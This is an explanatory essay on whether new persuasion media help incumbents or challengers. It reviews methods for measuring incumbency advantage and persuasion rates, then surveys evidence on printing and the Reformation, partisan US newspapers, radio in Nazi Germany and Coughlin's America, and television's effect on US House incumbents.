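# Whether New Persuasion Technologies Help Incumbents or Challengers

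## What it means for a technology to favor incumbents or challengers

Political actors use persuasion technologies to carry messages to people who might act on them. These technologies include printed pamphlets, radio speeches, television advertisements, social media posts and conversations with chatbots. Each time a new one has appeared, politicians and scholars have asked whether it helps those who hold power or those trying to replace them. They have answered both ways, often about the same medium. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people measure different things and give them the same name.

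An incumbent is whoever holds power, and a challenger is a candidate, party or movement trying to take it. Some challengers are outsiders, with no established party or elite behind them. Others are out-parties, which are large, well-funded organizations that are out of office. The distinction matters because the same technology can help an out-party without helping an outsider.

### Three contests

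Incumbents and challengers compete in three kinds of contest. In the candidate contest, an office-holder such as a member of Congress faces a rival for the seat. In the party contest, a governing party faces the opposition. In the regime contest, a ruling regime or established elite faces outsiders who want to displace it, through elections or by other means. A politician can be both incumbent and challenger at once, as when a long-serving senator from the opposition party is an incumbent in the candidate contest and a challenger in the party contest.

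The American midterm elections of November 2026 show how the results of the party contest can differ from those of the candidate contest. The Democrats, then the out-party, won the House of Representatives, and CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026) tracked the districts that changed hands. The governing party lost heavily, but that is a poor guide to how sitting members fared against their rivals, because many did not run again. ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026) attributed the turnover partly to a record number of open seats, where no incumbent was running.

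Television has helped different sides in different contests. In the candidate contest, the electoral advantage of US House incumbents grew sharply in the 1960s, when most homes already had television, though scholars dispute how much television contributed. In the party contest, one channel helped the party out of the White House. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow 2010), a review of field studies, reports that the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems raised the Republican vote in the 2000 presidential election, when a Democrat was president. In the regime contest, the same review reports that access to the independent station NTV in Russia in 1999 raised the vote for parties opposed to Vladimir Putin, then prime minister. In Switzerland, broadcasting rules favor the government. *Level Playing Field or Politics as Usual* (Fischer and Gilardi 2023) explains that only the federal executive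 may present its position on radio and television before each national referendum.

The claim that television favors incumbents is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies the contest, the place and who ran the station.

### Equalization and normalization

Much of the research uses the terms equalization and normalization. Equalization is the claim that a new technology narrows the gap between strong and weak political actors, and normalization is the claim that strong actors come to dominate the new technology as they dominated the old ones. *Party Competition on the Internet in the United States and Britain* (Margolis and Resnick, 1999) presented the two as rival hypotheses about the early web, and researchers have argued ever since over which one describes online politics.

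Margolis and Resnick proposed a demanding test for equalization, which requires major parties' lead over minor ones to be significantly smaller on the web than in the established news media. Fischer and Gilardi build on this test by distinguishing absolute from relative equalization. The same data can support opposite conclusions under the two definitions. If a governing party buys ten times as many newspaper advertisements as its challengers but publishes three times as many posts online, the result is normalization in absolute terms, because the party still leads, and equalization in relative terms, because its lead is smaller online.

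Heavy use of a technology also does not mean that a party has gained power from it. Gibson and McAllister (2015), in *Normalising or Equalising Party Competition*, argue that a claim that a technology favors either small or major parties is incomplete until someone connects its use to votes. A small party that posts more than its large rivals has not rebalanced the competition if it gains no support, nor has a major party entrenched itself with a polished website that moves no voters.

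Most of the literature on normalization compares large parties with small ones. In a two-party system the party out of power is also large, so normalization does not mean that the governing party wins. A technology that both major parties dominate can shut out outsiders for decades while the two take turns in government.

### Measuring the incumbency advantage

Office-holders who run again usually win. Of the 383 US House incumbents who reached the 2024 general election, 372 won, or 97%, according to *81% of House seats are already decided* by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for electoral reform. FairVote put the incumbency advantage in those elections at a record low of 1.1 percentage points. Its *U.S. House results can be predicted with 98% accuracy* explains that this figure measures how much better incumbents performed than non-incumbents after controlling for other factors.

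The two numbers are compatible because most districts lean heavily toward one party. In a highly conservative district, a Republican is likely to win with or without the benefits of office. *Estimating incumbency advantage and its variation* (Gelman and Huang, 2003) gives this as a reason not to use re-election rates to measure incumbency advantage. Incumbents have also already won at least once, and whatever won them that election, whether talent, local roots or a friendly electorate, will probably still help them in the next.

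The incumbency advantage is therefore a comparison with something that did not happen. In 1990 Gelman and King, in *Estimating Incumbency Advantage without Bias*, defined it as the vote share an incumbent legislator receives when running, minus the share the same party would have received in the same district, in the same year, with a new candidate. Only one of those elections ever takes place. To estimate the missing one they used a regression, a statistical method that compares cases while holding other measured factors fixed:

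v₂ = β₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂P + ψI

Here v₂ is the Democratic share of the two-party vote in a district at the current election, and v₁ is the share at the previous one. P is 1 if the Democrats hold the seat and −1 if the Republicans do. I is 1 if a Democratic incumbent is running, −1 if a Republican incumbent is running, and 0 if the seat is open. ψ is the incumbency advantage after the β terms account for the national swing and the district's partisan leaning.

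Suppose two Democratic districts each gave the party 60% of the vote in the last election. In one, the member runs again and wins 61%, while in the other, the member retires and a new Democrat wins 54%. The equation differs for the two districts only in the ψ term, so this pair would suggest an incumbency advantage of 7 points. The regression makes the same kind of comparison across all contested districts.

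Gelman and King deliberately did not control for the quality of the opponent. Incumbency scares away strong challengers, so controlling for weak opponents would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. They also conceded that the power to scare away every challenger is probably the biggest advantage of incumbency, and that no measure, including theirs, fully captures it. A technology that makes a credible campaign more expensive may have most of its effect on potential candidates who never run.

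They estimated that the advantage in House elections was about two points in the first half of the twentieth century. It later grew much larger and then shrank again. Jacobson's *It's Nothing Personal* found that it had fallen to levels last seen in the 1950s and linked the decline to stronger party loyalty and more straight-ticket voting. Anyone who claims that a technology raised or lowered the incumbency advantage has to consider that explanation too.

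A different method uses only very close elections. Lee (2005), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, reasoned that chance, such as the weather on election day, helps decide these races, so districts that the Democrats barely won should resemble districts they barely lost in every respect except who took the seat. He compared the two groups at the next election and found that a narrow win raised the party's vote share by about 8 points.

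Lee's figure measures the advantage to a party. Gelman (2005), in *Estimating the incumbent-party advantage and the incumbency advantage in House elections*, objected that this figure could be above zero even if holding office gave the individual member no advantage, provided that voters liked to stay with the same party. Erikson and Titiunik (2015), in *Using Regression Discontinuity to Uncover the Personal Incumbency Advantage*, then found that it also counts the personal advantage twice, because a Democrat has the benefits of office in the election after a narrow Democratic win and a Republican has them after a narrow Democratic loss. In a sample of northern House seats that had started out open, they measured a gap of 15.1 points between the two groups of districts and halved it to get a personal advantage of about 7.6. Published estimates can therefore differ by a factor of two even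 when they are based on the same votes.

An incumbency advantage can belong to the person or to the party. Fowler and Hall (2014), in *Disentangling the Personal and Partisan Incumbency Advantages*, separated the two using term limits in US state legislatures, which force members out regardless of popularity. They found a large personal advantage and a party advantage that they could not distinguish from zero. Voters do not seem to reward the title itself. In a survey experiment with 1,976 respondents, Brown (2014) found that incumbency status had little effect on respondents once he held the structural advantages of office constant. The advantage more likely comes from what accompanies the office, such as name recognition, fundraising and weak opponents, all of which a new medium can change.

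These methods suit the candidate and party contests but work poorly for the regime contest. Lee's comparison assumes that no one can control the exact vote count, and he notes that some kinds of electoral fraud would violate this assumption. A regime that counts the votes itself can easily violate it.

### The persuasion rate and natural experiments

The incumbency advantage measures where power sits. To compare the force of a leaflet with that of a television station, researchers need a measure of the message, and the usual one is the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, who change their behavior because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's formula amounts to this:

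f = 100 × Δy / (Δe × (1 − y₀))

Δy is the difference in behavior between the group that a campaign targeted and a comparison group. Δe is the difference in the share of each group that received the message. 1 − y₀ is the share of people who would not have acted without the message. A small change in turnout can reflect a high persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the targeted group received it, and 80% would have voted regardless, the mailing could have moved only 10% of the remaining 20%, or 2% of the group. It moved half of those people, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

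A high persuasion rate does not imply a large effect on an election, because the effect also depends on how many people the message reaches. Reach mattered more than persuasiveness in the cases of Fox News and NTV. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's table lists a persuasion rate of 11.6% for Fox and 7.7% for NTV. (They adjust the calculation for vote shares, so these rates do not follow directly from the formula.) Fox's availability raised exposure by just 3.7 points, so it moved the Republican share by only 0.4 points, from 56.0% to 56.4%. Exposure to NTV was 47 points higher where people could receive it, and its availability was associated with a rise in the vote for anti-Putin parties from 10.7% to 17.0%.

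The measure is best used for rough comparisons. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that it is an average that depends on the audience, the quality of the message and prior beliefs, so a rate from one election may not hold in another. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the commonly used version often overstates the true causal rate.

The Fox and NTV figures both come from natural experiments, because researchers cannot randomly assign television stations to a country as they can assign leaflets to households. They rely instead on chance or outside variation in who was exposed, such as which towns' cable systems happened to carry a channel. Lee's close elections are another natural experiment. The method works only if the exposed and unexposed groups were alike beforehand, which researchers can partly check by comparing earlier votes and other characteristics fixed before the exposure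 began. Even a sound natural experiment may measure a related quantity rather than the one of interest, as Erikson and Titiunik's factor of two illustrates.

### Four conditions

Four conditions recur in explanations of who gains from a new medium. The most discussed is entry cost, which is what a political actor must spend before the technology becomes useful. This cost is high for a television station and close to zero for a social media account. Gibson and McAllister attribute early hopes that the internet would help minor parties largely to low entry costs and direct access to people's homes.

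Control of the channel is the power to decide who may use a medium and what it carries. A licensing ministry, a newspaper owner or a platform company can hold this power. The Swiss rule on broadcasting is a mild form of it. Where a ruling regime has full control, a challenger's budget hardly matters.

Even cheap tools work better for users with more supporting resources, such as money, data, staff, fame and existing audiences. A gap between users can therefore survive on a medium that is open to all. In the 1990s, the US Libertarian Party built a website to rival those of the major parties. But Margolis and Resnick observed that it had fewer celebrities and less money to buy prominent placement on search engines, while elected Democrats and Republicans also appeared on government websites.

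Finally, the speed at which rivals copy matters, because an outsider that adopts a tool early has it to itself only until larger competitors catch up. According to Margolis and Resnick, American minor parties were once ahead of the major parties online but had largely lost that lead by 1996. Even a temporary lead can matter if an election takes place during it.

### An illustration: reach and cost

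A small model shows why a fall in cost does not settle the matter. The numbers are invented. A governing party has a budget of 10 and an opposition party a budget of 2. Each sends messages that land on voters at random, and "cost" is the price of sending an average of one message per voter. Some voters receive several messages and some none, so the share reached at least once is

reach = 1 − exp(−budget / cost)

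where exp is the exponential function. At a cost of 10 the governing party can afford one message per voter on average. About 37% of voters receive nothing, and it reaches the other 63%. The right-hand columns of the table show the same contest when the governing party controls the channel and blocks nine of every ten opposition messages.

| Cost | Governing party's reach | Opposition's reach, open channel | Gap in points | Opposition's reach, 90% blocked | Gap in points |
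|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 8 | 0.2% | 9 |
| 10 | 63% | 18% | 45 | 2% | 61 |
| 1 | 100% | 86% | 14 | 18% | 82 |

On the open channel, the gap widens and then narrows as the cost falls. It peaks at a cost of about 5, where the governing party reaches 87% of voters and the opposition 33%. When a medium is very expensive, neither side reaches many people. As it becomes affordable, the richer side pulls ahead, and the poorer side catches up only when the richer side runs out of new voters to reach. The ratio between their reach drops steadily, from nearly five to one to almost level, so tracking it alone would miss that the opposition falls much further behind in percentage points before the gap narrows.

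Reaching voters does not always persuade them. Suppose each side starts with half the electorate, messages have a persuasion rate of 5%, and the two sides' messages cancel out for anyone who receives both. The 45-point gap in reach at a cost of 10 would then shift about 1.1 points of vote share to the governing party, as much as the entire House incumbency advantage FairVote estimated for 2024.

Even at a given cost, supporting resources and copying affect which side gains. If better data made each of the governing party's messages as effective as two, its reach at a cost of 10 would rise from 63% to 86%, while the opposition's would stay at 18%. If the governing party were slow to adopt the medium, the opposition would have an 18-point lead in reach until the governing party began using it.

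A governing party that controls the channel can reverse the effect of falling costs. If it blocks nine in ten of the opposition's messages, the gap in reach grows with every fall in cost shown in the table and reaches 82 points at a cost of 1, compared with 14 points on an open channel. Blocking nine in ten messages has the same effect as charging the opposition ten times the price, so a further tenfold fall in cost would offset the block and bring the opposition's reach back to 86%. Under a complete block, the opposition reaches no one at any price, and each fall in cost extends only the governing party's reach.

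## Printing, newspapers and radio up to 1945

### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first movable-type press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Together with cheaper paper and oil-based ink, the press cut the price of books by around 85%, which is most of one tenfold step in the model above. The Catholic Church, the incumbent in the regime contest that followed, adopted printing early. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) counts it among the printers' biggest early customers. The Church ordered indulgences, papal decrees, devotional works and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

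Martin Luther began his public attack on church practices in 1517, and by 1520 he had written 30 publications that sold more than 300,000 copies. Much Protestant writing appeared in pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud to people who could not read. Printers seldom shipped them far, because transport was expensive and no copyright law stopped a printer in the next city from printing his own edition. People who lived near a press could therefore get them more cheaply, and Rubin used this difference to test whether printing helped the Reformation spread.

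Rubin recorded which cities in Central and Western Europe had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. A simple comparison of cities with and without a press is misleading because printers settled in large commercial and university cities, which differed from smaller ones in many other ways. In the raw data, cities with a press were less likely to turn Protestant. Once Rubin accounted for city size and self-government, the relationship became positive but too weak to distinguish from chance. He then used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning a factor that influenced whether a city had a press but should not have affected its religion in any other way. He chose Mainz because printing had spread outward from there in rough circles.

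By this method, a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 points by 1600. Rubin suggests that politics and the wider spread of printing mattered more as the century went on. The published article, Rubin (2014), puts the effect at 29 points or more by 1600. These figures depend heavily on the instrument. Mainz lay inside the Holy Roman Empire, a group of mostly German states where the Reformation began, so cities near Mainz could have been receptive to Protestantism for reasons other than printing. Rubin controlled for region and for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, the home cities of Luther's movement and its Swiss counterpart, which partly addresses this problem. Even with these controls, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

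Competition among printers may help explain why the reformers gained more from the press than the Church did. The presence of presses alone does not explain it, because a press can print for either side. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold used data on all known books and pamphlets printed in German-speaking Europe between 1454 and 1600, and found that cities with more competing firms in 1517 went on to produce more Protestant material. A plausible reason is that a lone printer who depended on orders from the Church or the city council had much to lose by printing Luther, whereas among several rivals someone was likely to take the risk for the sales.

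Local demand for Protestant books could also have caused the competition among printers. Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* addresses this by using the deaths of printers, whose timing has little to do with a city's religious mood. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* shows that after an owner died, the firm printed much less, but new firms entered and the city had more competition for years. A later rise in Protestant printing therefore points to competition as the cause. *New media and competition* also links Protestant printing to changes in cities' institutions.

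Many of those who gained already had some standing in their own cities. Reformers were usually literate priests and scholars who held posts in the Church and could preach from its pulpits. A break with Rome strengthened city councils and princes, so they often welcomed the reformers. Germany may also have been a special case. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that reformers dominated the German press in Luther's early years but doubt that the same can be assumed of the rest of Europe.

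### Licensing and censorship

The Church had tried to control printing before Luther. A papal order required printers to get approval from local church authorities before they published anything. Leo X repeated the order in 1515, and Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books* infers from this that printers had ignored it. Rubin doubts that the Church could have suppressed printing even if it had wanted to, since many of the universities, then the main centers of learning, were outside its control. Political division made suppression even harder, because a printer banned by one ruler could set up shop under another.

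After the Reformation began, the Catholic Church issued indexes of forbidden books, which blacklisted Protestant authors and anyone else whose ideas it considered contrary to its doctrine. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, in *Freedom of the Press?*, digitized the full set of censored books and found that the indexes reduced the printing of forbidden authors. But compliance depended on local rulers. In an article for the CAGE Research Centre (2022), they add that censorship encouraged creative people to move from places that suppressed the press to places that resisted. Governments that filter the internet now try to prevent similar escapes from censorship.

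Licensing also rewarded printers for obeying the censors. A licensed printer had a large Catholic market to himself. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* gives the example of Christophe Plantin, an Antwerp printer who published more than forty editions of a single approved prayer book. Forbidden titles circulated secretly or came from presses that the censors could not reach.

Catholic rulers used force as well as censorship in the territory they held or regained. The Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants in the Low Countries between 1523 and 1555, and the Counter-Reformation brought many Austrian cities back to Catholicism later in the century. The effect of censorship is hard to separate from that of force, because the places that enforced the indexes of banned books most strictly were often those where open Protestants risked their lives.

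### Newspapers and governing parties in the United States

By the late nineteenth century, the United States had hundreds of daily newspapers that the government did not license, many of them openly Republican or Democratic. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011), in *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, recorded when daily papers opened and closed from 1869 to 2004 and concentrated on the years up to 1928. They relied on the exact timing of these events because a growing town may attract a newspaper and change its politics for the same reasons. Political change caused by growth should be gradual, whereas an effect of the newspaper should appear when the paper opens.

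Gentzkow and colleagues estimated that one additional newspaper raised turnout in presidential and congressional elections by about 0.3 percentage points, with most of the effect coming from the first paper in a market. Partisan newspapers had no detectable effect on party vote shares, and the margins of error were narrow enough to exclude even moderate effects. They also found no clear evidence that newspapers systematically helped or hurt incumbents. This average is unlikely to hide large effects that cancel out, such as Republican papers helping Republican incumbents and Democratic papers hurting them, because those effects would probably have shown up in party vote shares.

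Governing parties might still have gained by winning over the press. States handed out printing contracts, official notices and jobs, and newspapers that supported the governor might receive some of them. In *Do Newspapers Serve The State?*, Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues (2015) tested whether this patronage changed the press between 1869 and 1928. They tracked how many Republican and Democratic dailies opened and closed, along with their prices, circulation, page counts and content. They compared states where control of the governorship or legislature changed hands with states where it did not. They also applied Lee's logic of close elections to close races for governor and to legislatures with small majorities.

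With both methods, Gentzkow and colleagues found no effect of the governing party on the partisan makeup of the press, and they could rule out even modest effects. They found little sign of influence where the political stakes were high or where newspapers had little commercial revenue to lose. The exception was the South during Reconstruction, after the Civil War, when Republican governments backed by federal troops ruled the defeated states.

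Readers' political preferences probably explain much of this. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (2008), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson found that households preferred newspapers that shared their politics, and that newspapers catered to local tastes but also tried to differ from their competitors. A Democratic paper that switched sides to please a Republican governor would have lost its readers and competed directly with the local Republican paper. The same preference helps to explain why partisan papers changed so few votes, since many of their readers already agreed with them.

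A competitive press can help incumbents. Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014), in *Meet the Press*, found that in medium-sized and large Italian cities between 1993 and 2010, a new newspaper raised the sitting mayor's chance of re-election and made the city government more efficient. Mayors who know that reporters are watching may govern better and win re-election for that reason, rather than through slanted coverage.

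### Radio in Germany

German radio began in 1923 and 1924, when the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters. Their programs were mostly music, literature, lectures and weather. In 1929, German nationalists forced a referendum on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles. The government responded by adding pro-government political news. Other parties received airtime, but the Nazis and the Communists did not. On January 30, 1933, Adolf Hitler became chancellor and gained control of the stations. The Nazis used radio more heavily than any German party had before in the campaign for the country's last partly competitive election, held five weeks later.

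Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Some historians have believed him, while others think his boasts misled later scholars. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic test of his claim.

Towns with good reception differed from towns without it in ways that also affected how people voted, so a simple comparison between them would prove little. Adena and colleagues measured exposure by the local rate of radio subscriptions, available for 1931 to 1933, and by signal strength, which they calculated for every locality from 1928 to 1938. For signal strength they used the Irregular Terrain Model, a program that predicts reception from the transmitter's power and location and the terrain in between. They then followed the same localities from one election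 to the next as coverage expanded and the content changed. Comparing each place with itself removes the influence of its permanent characteristics, such as religion.

The Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with a radio signal while the government's message was on the air, and faster once the Nazis controlled the stations, as we would expect if radio content affected votes. As a standard check, Adena and colleagues also looked at outcomes from the years before political broadcasts began, and found no effect of radio on them.

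| Election | Political content on the radio | Nazi vote | Estimated effect of radio on the Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | Almost none | 2.6% | Not applicable |
| September 1930 | Pro-government, Nazis barred | 18.2% | −4.1 points |
| July 1932 | Pro-government, Nazis barred | 37.3% | Negative |
| November 1932 | Pro-government, Nazis barred | 33.1% | Negative |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 43.9% | +2.9 points |

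The figures for 1930 and 1933 come from calculations of what would have happened without radio. In 1930 the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote, close behind the largest party, the Social Democrats, with 24.5%. In March 1933 they would have won 41.0%. The 2.9 points that radio added were about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932. Adena and colleagues call the effects modest but important, and note that the 1933 broadcasts ran for only five weeks and were aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

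To win that election, the Nazis also suppressed left-wing newspapers, attacked Social Democratic meetings and arrested Communist leaders. These measures affected places with and without radio reception, so comparing the two removes most of their influence, unless the Nazis used more force where the signal was strong.

While the government controlled political broadcasts, radio reduced support for the nationalists' referendum and raised the vote for Paul von Hindenburg, the sitting president, when Hitler ran against him in 1932. Radio had no effect on Nazi party membership until the Nazis controlled broadcasting, when it began to bring in new members.

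Once the regime had abolished free elections, vote shares no longer measured opinion, so Adena and colleagues used the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after other Germans had denounced them, and the number of antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, radio exposure increased both. The increase was largest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the study measured partly by whether a town had carried out a pogrom during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In places with a sizable Jewish community but little history of antisemitism, radio exposure reduced both. The regime's message backfired among people who were inclined to reject it, even though the regime completely controlled radio by then.

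### Radio in the United States

Private companies owned most American radio stations, and both the president and his critics could get on the air. Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, used radio for his Fireside Chats, informal talks to the whole country. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, studied the 1935 chat in which Roosevelt presented his new social policies. Spending on durable goods rose more in cities with greater exposure to the broadcast. Buying goods is very different from voting, but the result suggests that listeners believed Roosevelt enough to spend money because of what he said.

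Radio also changed how governments spent public money. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, found that counties with many radio listeners received more funds from a major relief program of the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression. The effect remained large after he controlled for poverty, unemployment and other variables. Strömberg (1999), in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, reasons that voters who follow the mass media are more likely to respond to promises and to blame politicians for cuts that hurt them, so politicians have more to gain by spending on them. If 60% of voters in one county hear about a new grant, but only 30% do in an equally poor county, the same grant earns credit with twice the share of voters in the first county.

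Radio owners benefited most clearly. Incumbents may also have benefited, because they could hand out relief that challengers could only promise. But radio listeners heard about cuts as well as grants, and Strömberg measured where the money went, not its effect on votes.

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, is the best-documented case of an outsider using radio against a sitting president. He bought time on private stations and drew about 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s with a mix of populism, antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. He supported Roosevelt at first but had turned against him by the 1936 election. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated how much the broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's vote, using differences in signal strength caused by terrain, much as Adena and colleagues did for Germany.

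Wang found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts, roughly the typical difference between places, lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points. The effect was larger among Catholics and persisted after Coughlin left the air. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, more than twice the rate for Fox News and above the 6% to 20% that most studies of news media have found. Coughlin's authority as a priest probably contributed, so the figure reflects him and his audience as much as radio.

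Although Coughlin could take votes from Roosevelt, he could not use them to win power for his own side. Roosevelt won in 1936 by one of the largest margins in American history, and the minor-party candidate Coughlin backed received about 2% of the vote.

Coughlin's career ended because others had authority over him. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the US government investigated him for sedition after he continued to oppose American involvement in the Second World War. Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin* recounts that Archbishop Edward Mooney ordered him on May 1, 1942, to stop all activities outside his parish. He obeyed his church, though he believed he could have resisted. "The people would have supported me," he told an interviewer decades later, as quoted in PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022).

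### Control of the channel or the medium itself

Germany provides the best evidence that control of the channel mattered more than the medium. The technology, the country and most of the listeners were the same in November 1932 and March 1933, yet radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed when control of the stations changed. Because a government ran political broadcasting in both periods, the results would also fit the explanation that radio favors whoever governs. Coughlin's case counts against that explanation. He held no office, but private stations were willing to sell him airtime, and his broadcasts reduced a sitting president's vote.

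Control of a medium seems to matter most when it is exclusive. An American publisher in 1900 controlled his own newspaper but could not stop rivals from opening, and partisan papers did not measurably change party vote shares. In Germany in 1931, radio listeners who disliked the government's political news could not switch to a domestic station that carried the Nazis.

Even exclusive control of radio did not save the Weimar government. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while the party was barred from the air, and radio reduced its share by only about four percentage points in 1930. The Depression, rallies, posters and the party's own newspapers outweighed the broadcasts. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 through negotiations between Hindenburg and a former chancellor, Franz von Papen, who thought that they could restrain him. The Nazis gained control of the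 stations through that appointment rather than by persuading people, and radio then helped them consolidate power.

Another reason Strömberg's result fits the argument poorly is that counties with more radio listeners received more relief money, regardless of who ran the stations. A medium can shift political influence just by changing which voters are informed. The Italian mayors who did better after a newspaper opened may be another example.

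The medium is also hard to separate from control of it, because some technologies are much easier to control than others. Dittmar's data cover more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1454 and 1600. These cities were under many different rulers, and a pamphlet banned in one could be reprinted in the next. German radio depended on a few transmitters and regional companies in which the state already had a stake, and Hitler's government took them over within weeks.

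## Television from the 1950s to the 1990s

In the early 1950s, incumbency added about 2 or 3 percentage points to a US House member's share of the vote, and by the second half of the 1960s it added around 8. Television stations multiplied over the same period, after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ended a freeze on new station licenses that had lasted from 1948 to 1952. The number of congressional districts with at least one station rose from 158 in 1952 to 346 in 1970. Prior (2006), in *The Incumbent in the Living Room*, argued that the spread of television helped cause the rise in the incumbency advantage.

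### Free airtime for members of Congress

National network news largely ignored House members who did not chair an important committee, so any benefit from television had to come from local stations. From 1953, Congress had studios where members could record television reports for their districts. A five-minute film cost a member about $12 there and might have cost several hundred dollars elsewhere. In 1959, 160 representatives used the studios at least every two weeks, and by 1973 the studios had 353 regular users.

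Local stations were happy to broadcast these films. FCC rules required them to devote some airtime to news and public affairs, and a report from Washington filled it at almost no cost. By 1964, 60% of representatives regularly used free time on stations back home, and a few stations paid for the film. During a campaign, equal-time rules took members' own programs off the air, but stations could still use short clips from the congressional studios in their newscasts. In 1965, about 40% of households with a television in the 100 biggest markets watched the early local news on an average weekday evening.

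A challenger had no studio or regular program and had to pay market rates to appear. Getting on television therefore cost incumbents almost nothing and challengers a lot, even though private companies owned the stations and nobody barred challengers from them.

To test whether this changed votes, Prior counted the commercial stations in each district and matched the counts to national election surveys from 1958 to 1970. He expected the first station to matter most, so he used the logarithm of the count, which gives each additional station less weight. His controls included the incumbent's seniority, the challenger's experience and whether the respondent lived in a city.

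Television's effect on support for incumbents depended on voters' education. Among voters with eight years of schooling or less, the probability of voting for the incumbent was 56% in a district with no station, 64% with three stations and 65% with five. Television had essentially no effect on voters of average education. Less-educated people in districts with more stations also knew more about their incumbent, but no more about the challenger. Television news took less effort to follow than a newspaper, and in a 1960 survey almost half of the least-educated respondents said it gave them the clearest understanding of candidates and issues, compared with fewer than 15% of the most educated.

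The effect was also concentrated among people who said they followed the campaign on television. Prior found no such difference when he divided the sample by newspaper reading or radio listening. If livelier campaigns in districts with stations had caused the effect, newspaper readers there should have moved toward the incumbent too.

He then analyzed official returns from 1948 to 1970, adding the number of television stations to a version of Gelman and King's regression. Television contributed half a point or less to the incumbency advantage through most of the 1950s, and 2.8 points in 1968. From 1966 to 1970 it accounted for between a quarter and a third of the advantage, depending on how the advantage was measured. The delay is plausible because many early sets could not receive the newer UHF stations, local newscasts were short, and television became Americans' main source of news only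 in the mid-1960s.

The survey and the official returns do not fully agree. In the survey model, the effect declines steadily with education and is about zero for the average voter, which implies that gains among less-educated voters roughly cancel losses among more-educated ones. The official returns, however, show a net gain for incumbents. A net gain is possible because the estimated losses were too small to distinguish from zero, but the survey is better evidence of a shift among less-educated voters than of a 2.8-point effect on whole districts.

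Prior also mostly compared different districts. He acknowledged that following the same district before and after its first station arrived would have been more convincing, but redistricting, retirements and uncontested races left too few cases. When he restricted the analysis to changes within districts whose boundaries had stayed the same for at least three elections, the estimate barely changed. Nobody has a systematic record of what the stations broadcast in those years.

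### Senators and governors

Ansolabehere, Snowberg and Snyder (2006), in *Television and the Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections*, reached a different conclusion in the same year. They made use of television markets that cross state lines. Van Wert County, Ohio, for example, is in the Fort Wayne, Indiana, market, while neighboring Mercer County is in the Dayton, Ohio, market. Voters in both counties elect the same governor and senators, but those in Van Wert watch stations whose audience lives mostly in Indiana. If local coverage helps incumbents, Ohio's governor should do better in Mercer County than in Van Wert, other things being equal.

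Ansolabehere and colleagues made this comparison for Senate and governors' races from the 1950s to the 1990s. The effect of television was small and statistically insignificant, so they could not tell whether it was positive or negative.

Prior compared places with more and fewer stations, while the study across state lines compared people who all had television but saw different local news. The second comparison would miss any benefit that incumbents got in both kinds of market, such as from advertising. But free local coverage was central to Prior's explanation, so the comparison is a reasonable test of it, provided that out-of-state stations covered these incumbents less. Prior objected that nobody can verify that they did in the 1950s and 1960s. He added that incumbents might dominate out-of-state stations just as much, because they could more easily afford the expensive advertising there.

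More recent data support the assumption about coverage. Moskowitz (2021), in *Local News, Information, and the Nationalization of U.S. Elections*, searched 2016 transcripts from 99 local stations and found that a governor received about 1.5 more mentions per hour in a market entirely inside the state than in one almost entirely outside it. For a senator, the difference was about 0.5.

Differences in period could also matter. Prior's data end in 1970, and he suspected that the benefit faded soon afterward. An effect limited to the 1960s would be harder to detect in an average over four decades.

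The difference in office is a better-supported explanation. Using surveys from 2012 and 2016, Moskowitz found that living in a fully in-state television market raised the share of people who could say how liberal or conservative their senator was by about 8 percentage points, and the share who could do the same for the senator's challenger by about 10. Local television informed voters about both candidates, so it need not have favored either. In Prior's House data, television informed voters only about the incumbent. A Senate challenger gets news coverage across a whole state, but a House challenger may share a station with candidates from a dozen other districts. Prior found that television helped House incumbents more where their stations also served many other districts. But the two sets of surveys are about 50 years apart, so they cannot show what voters learned about Senate challengers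 in 1966.

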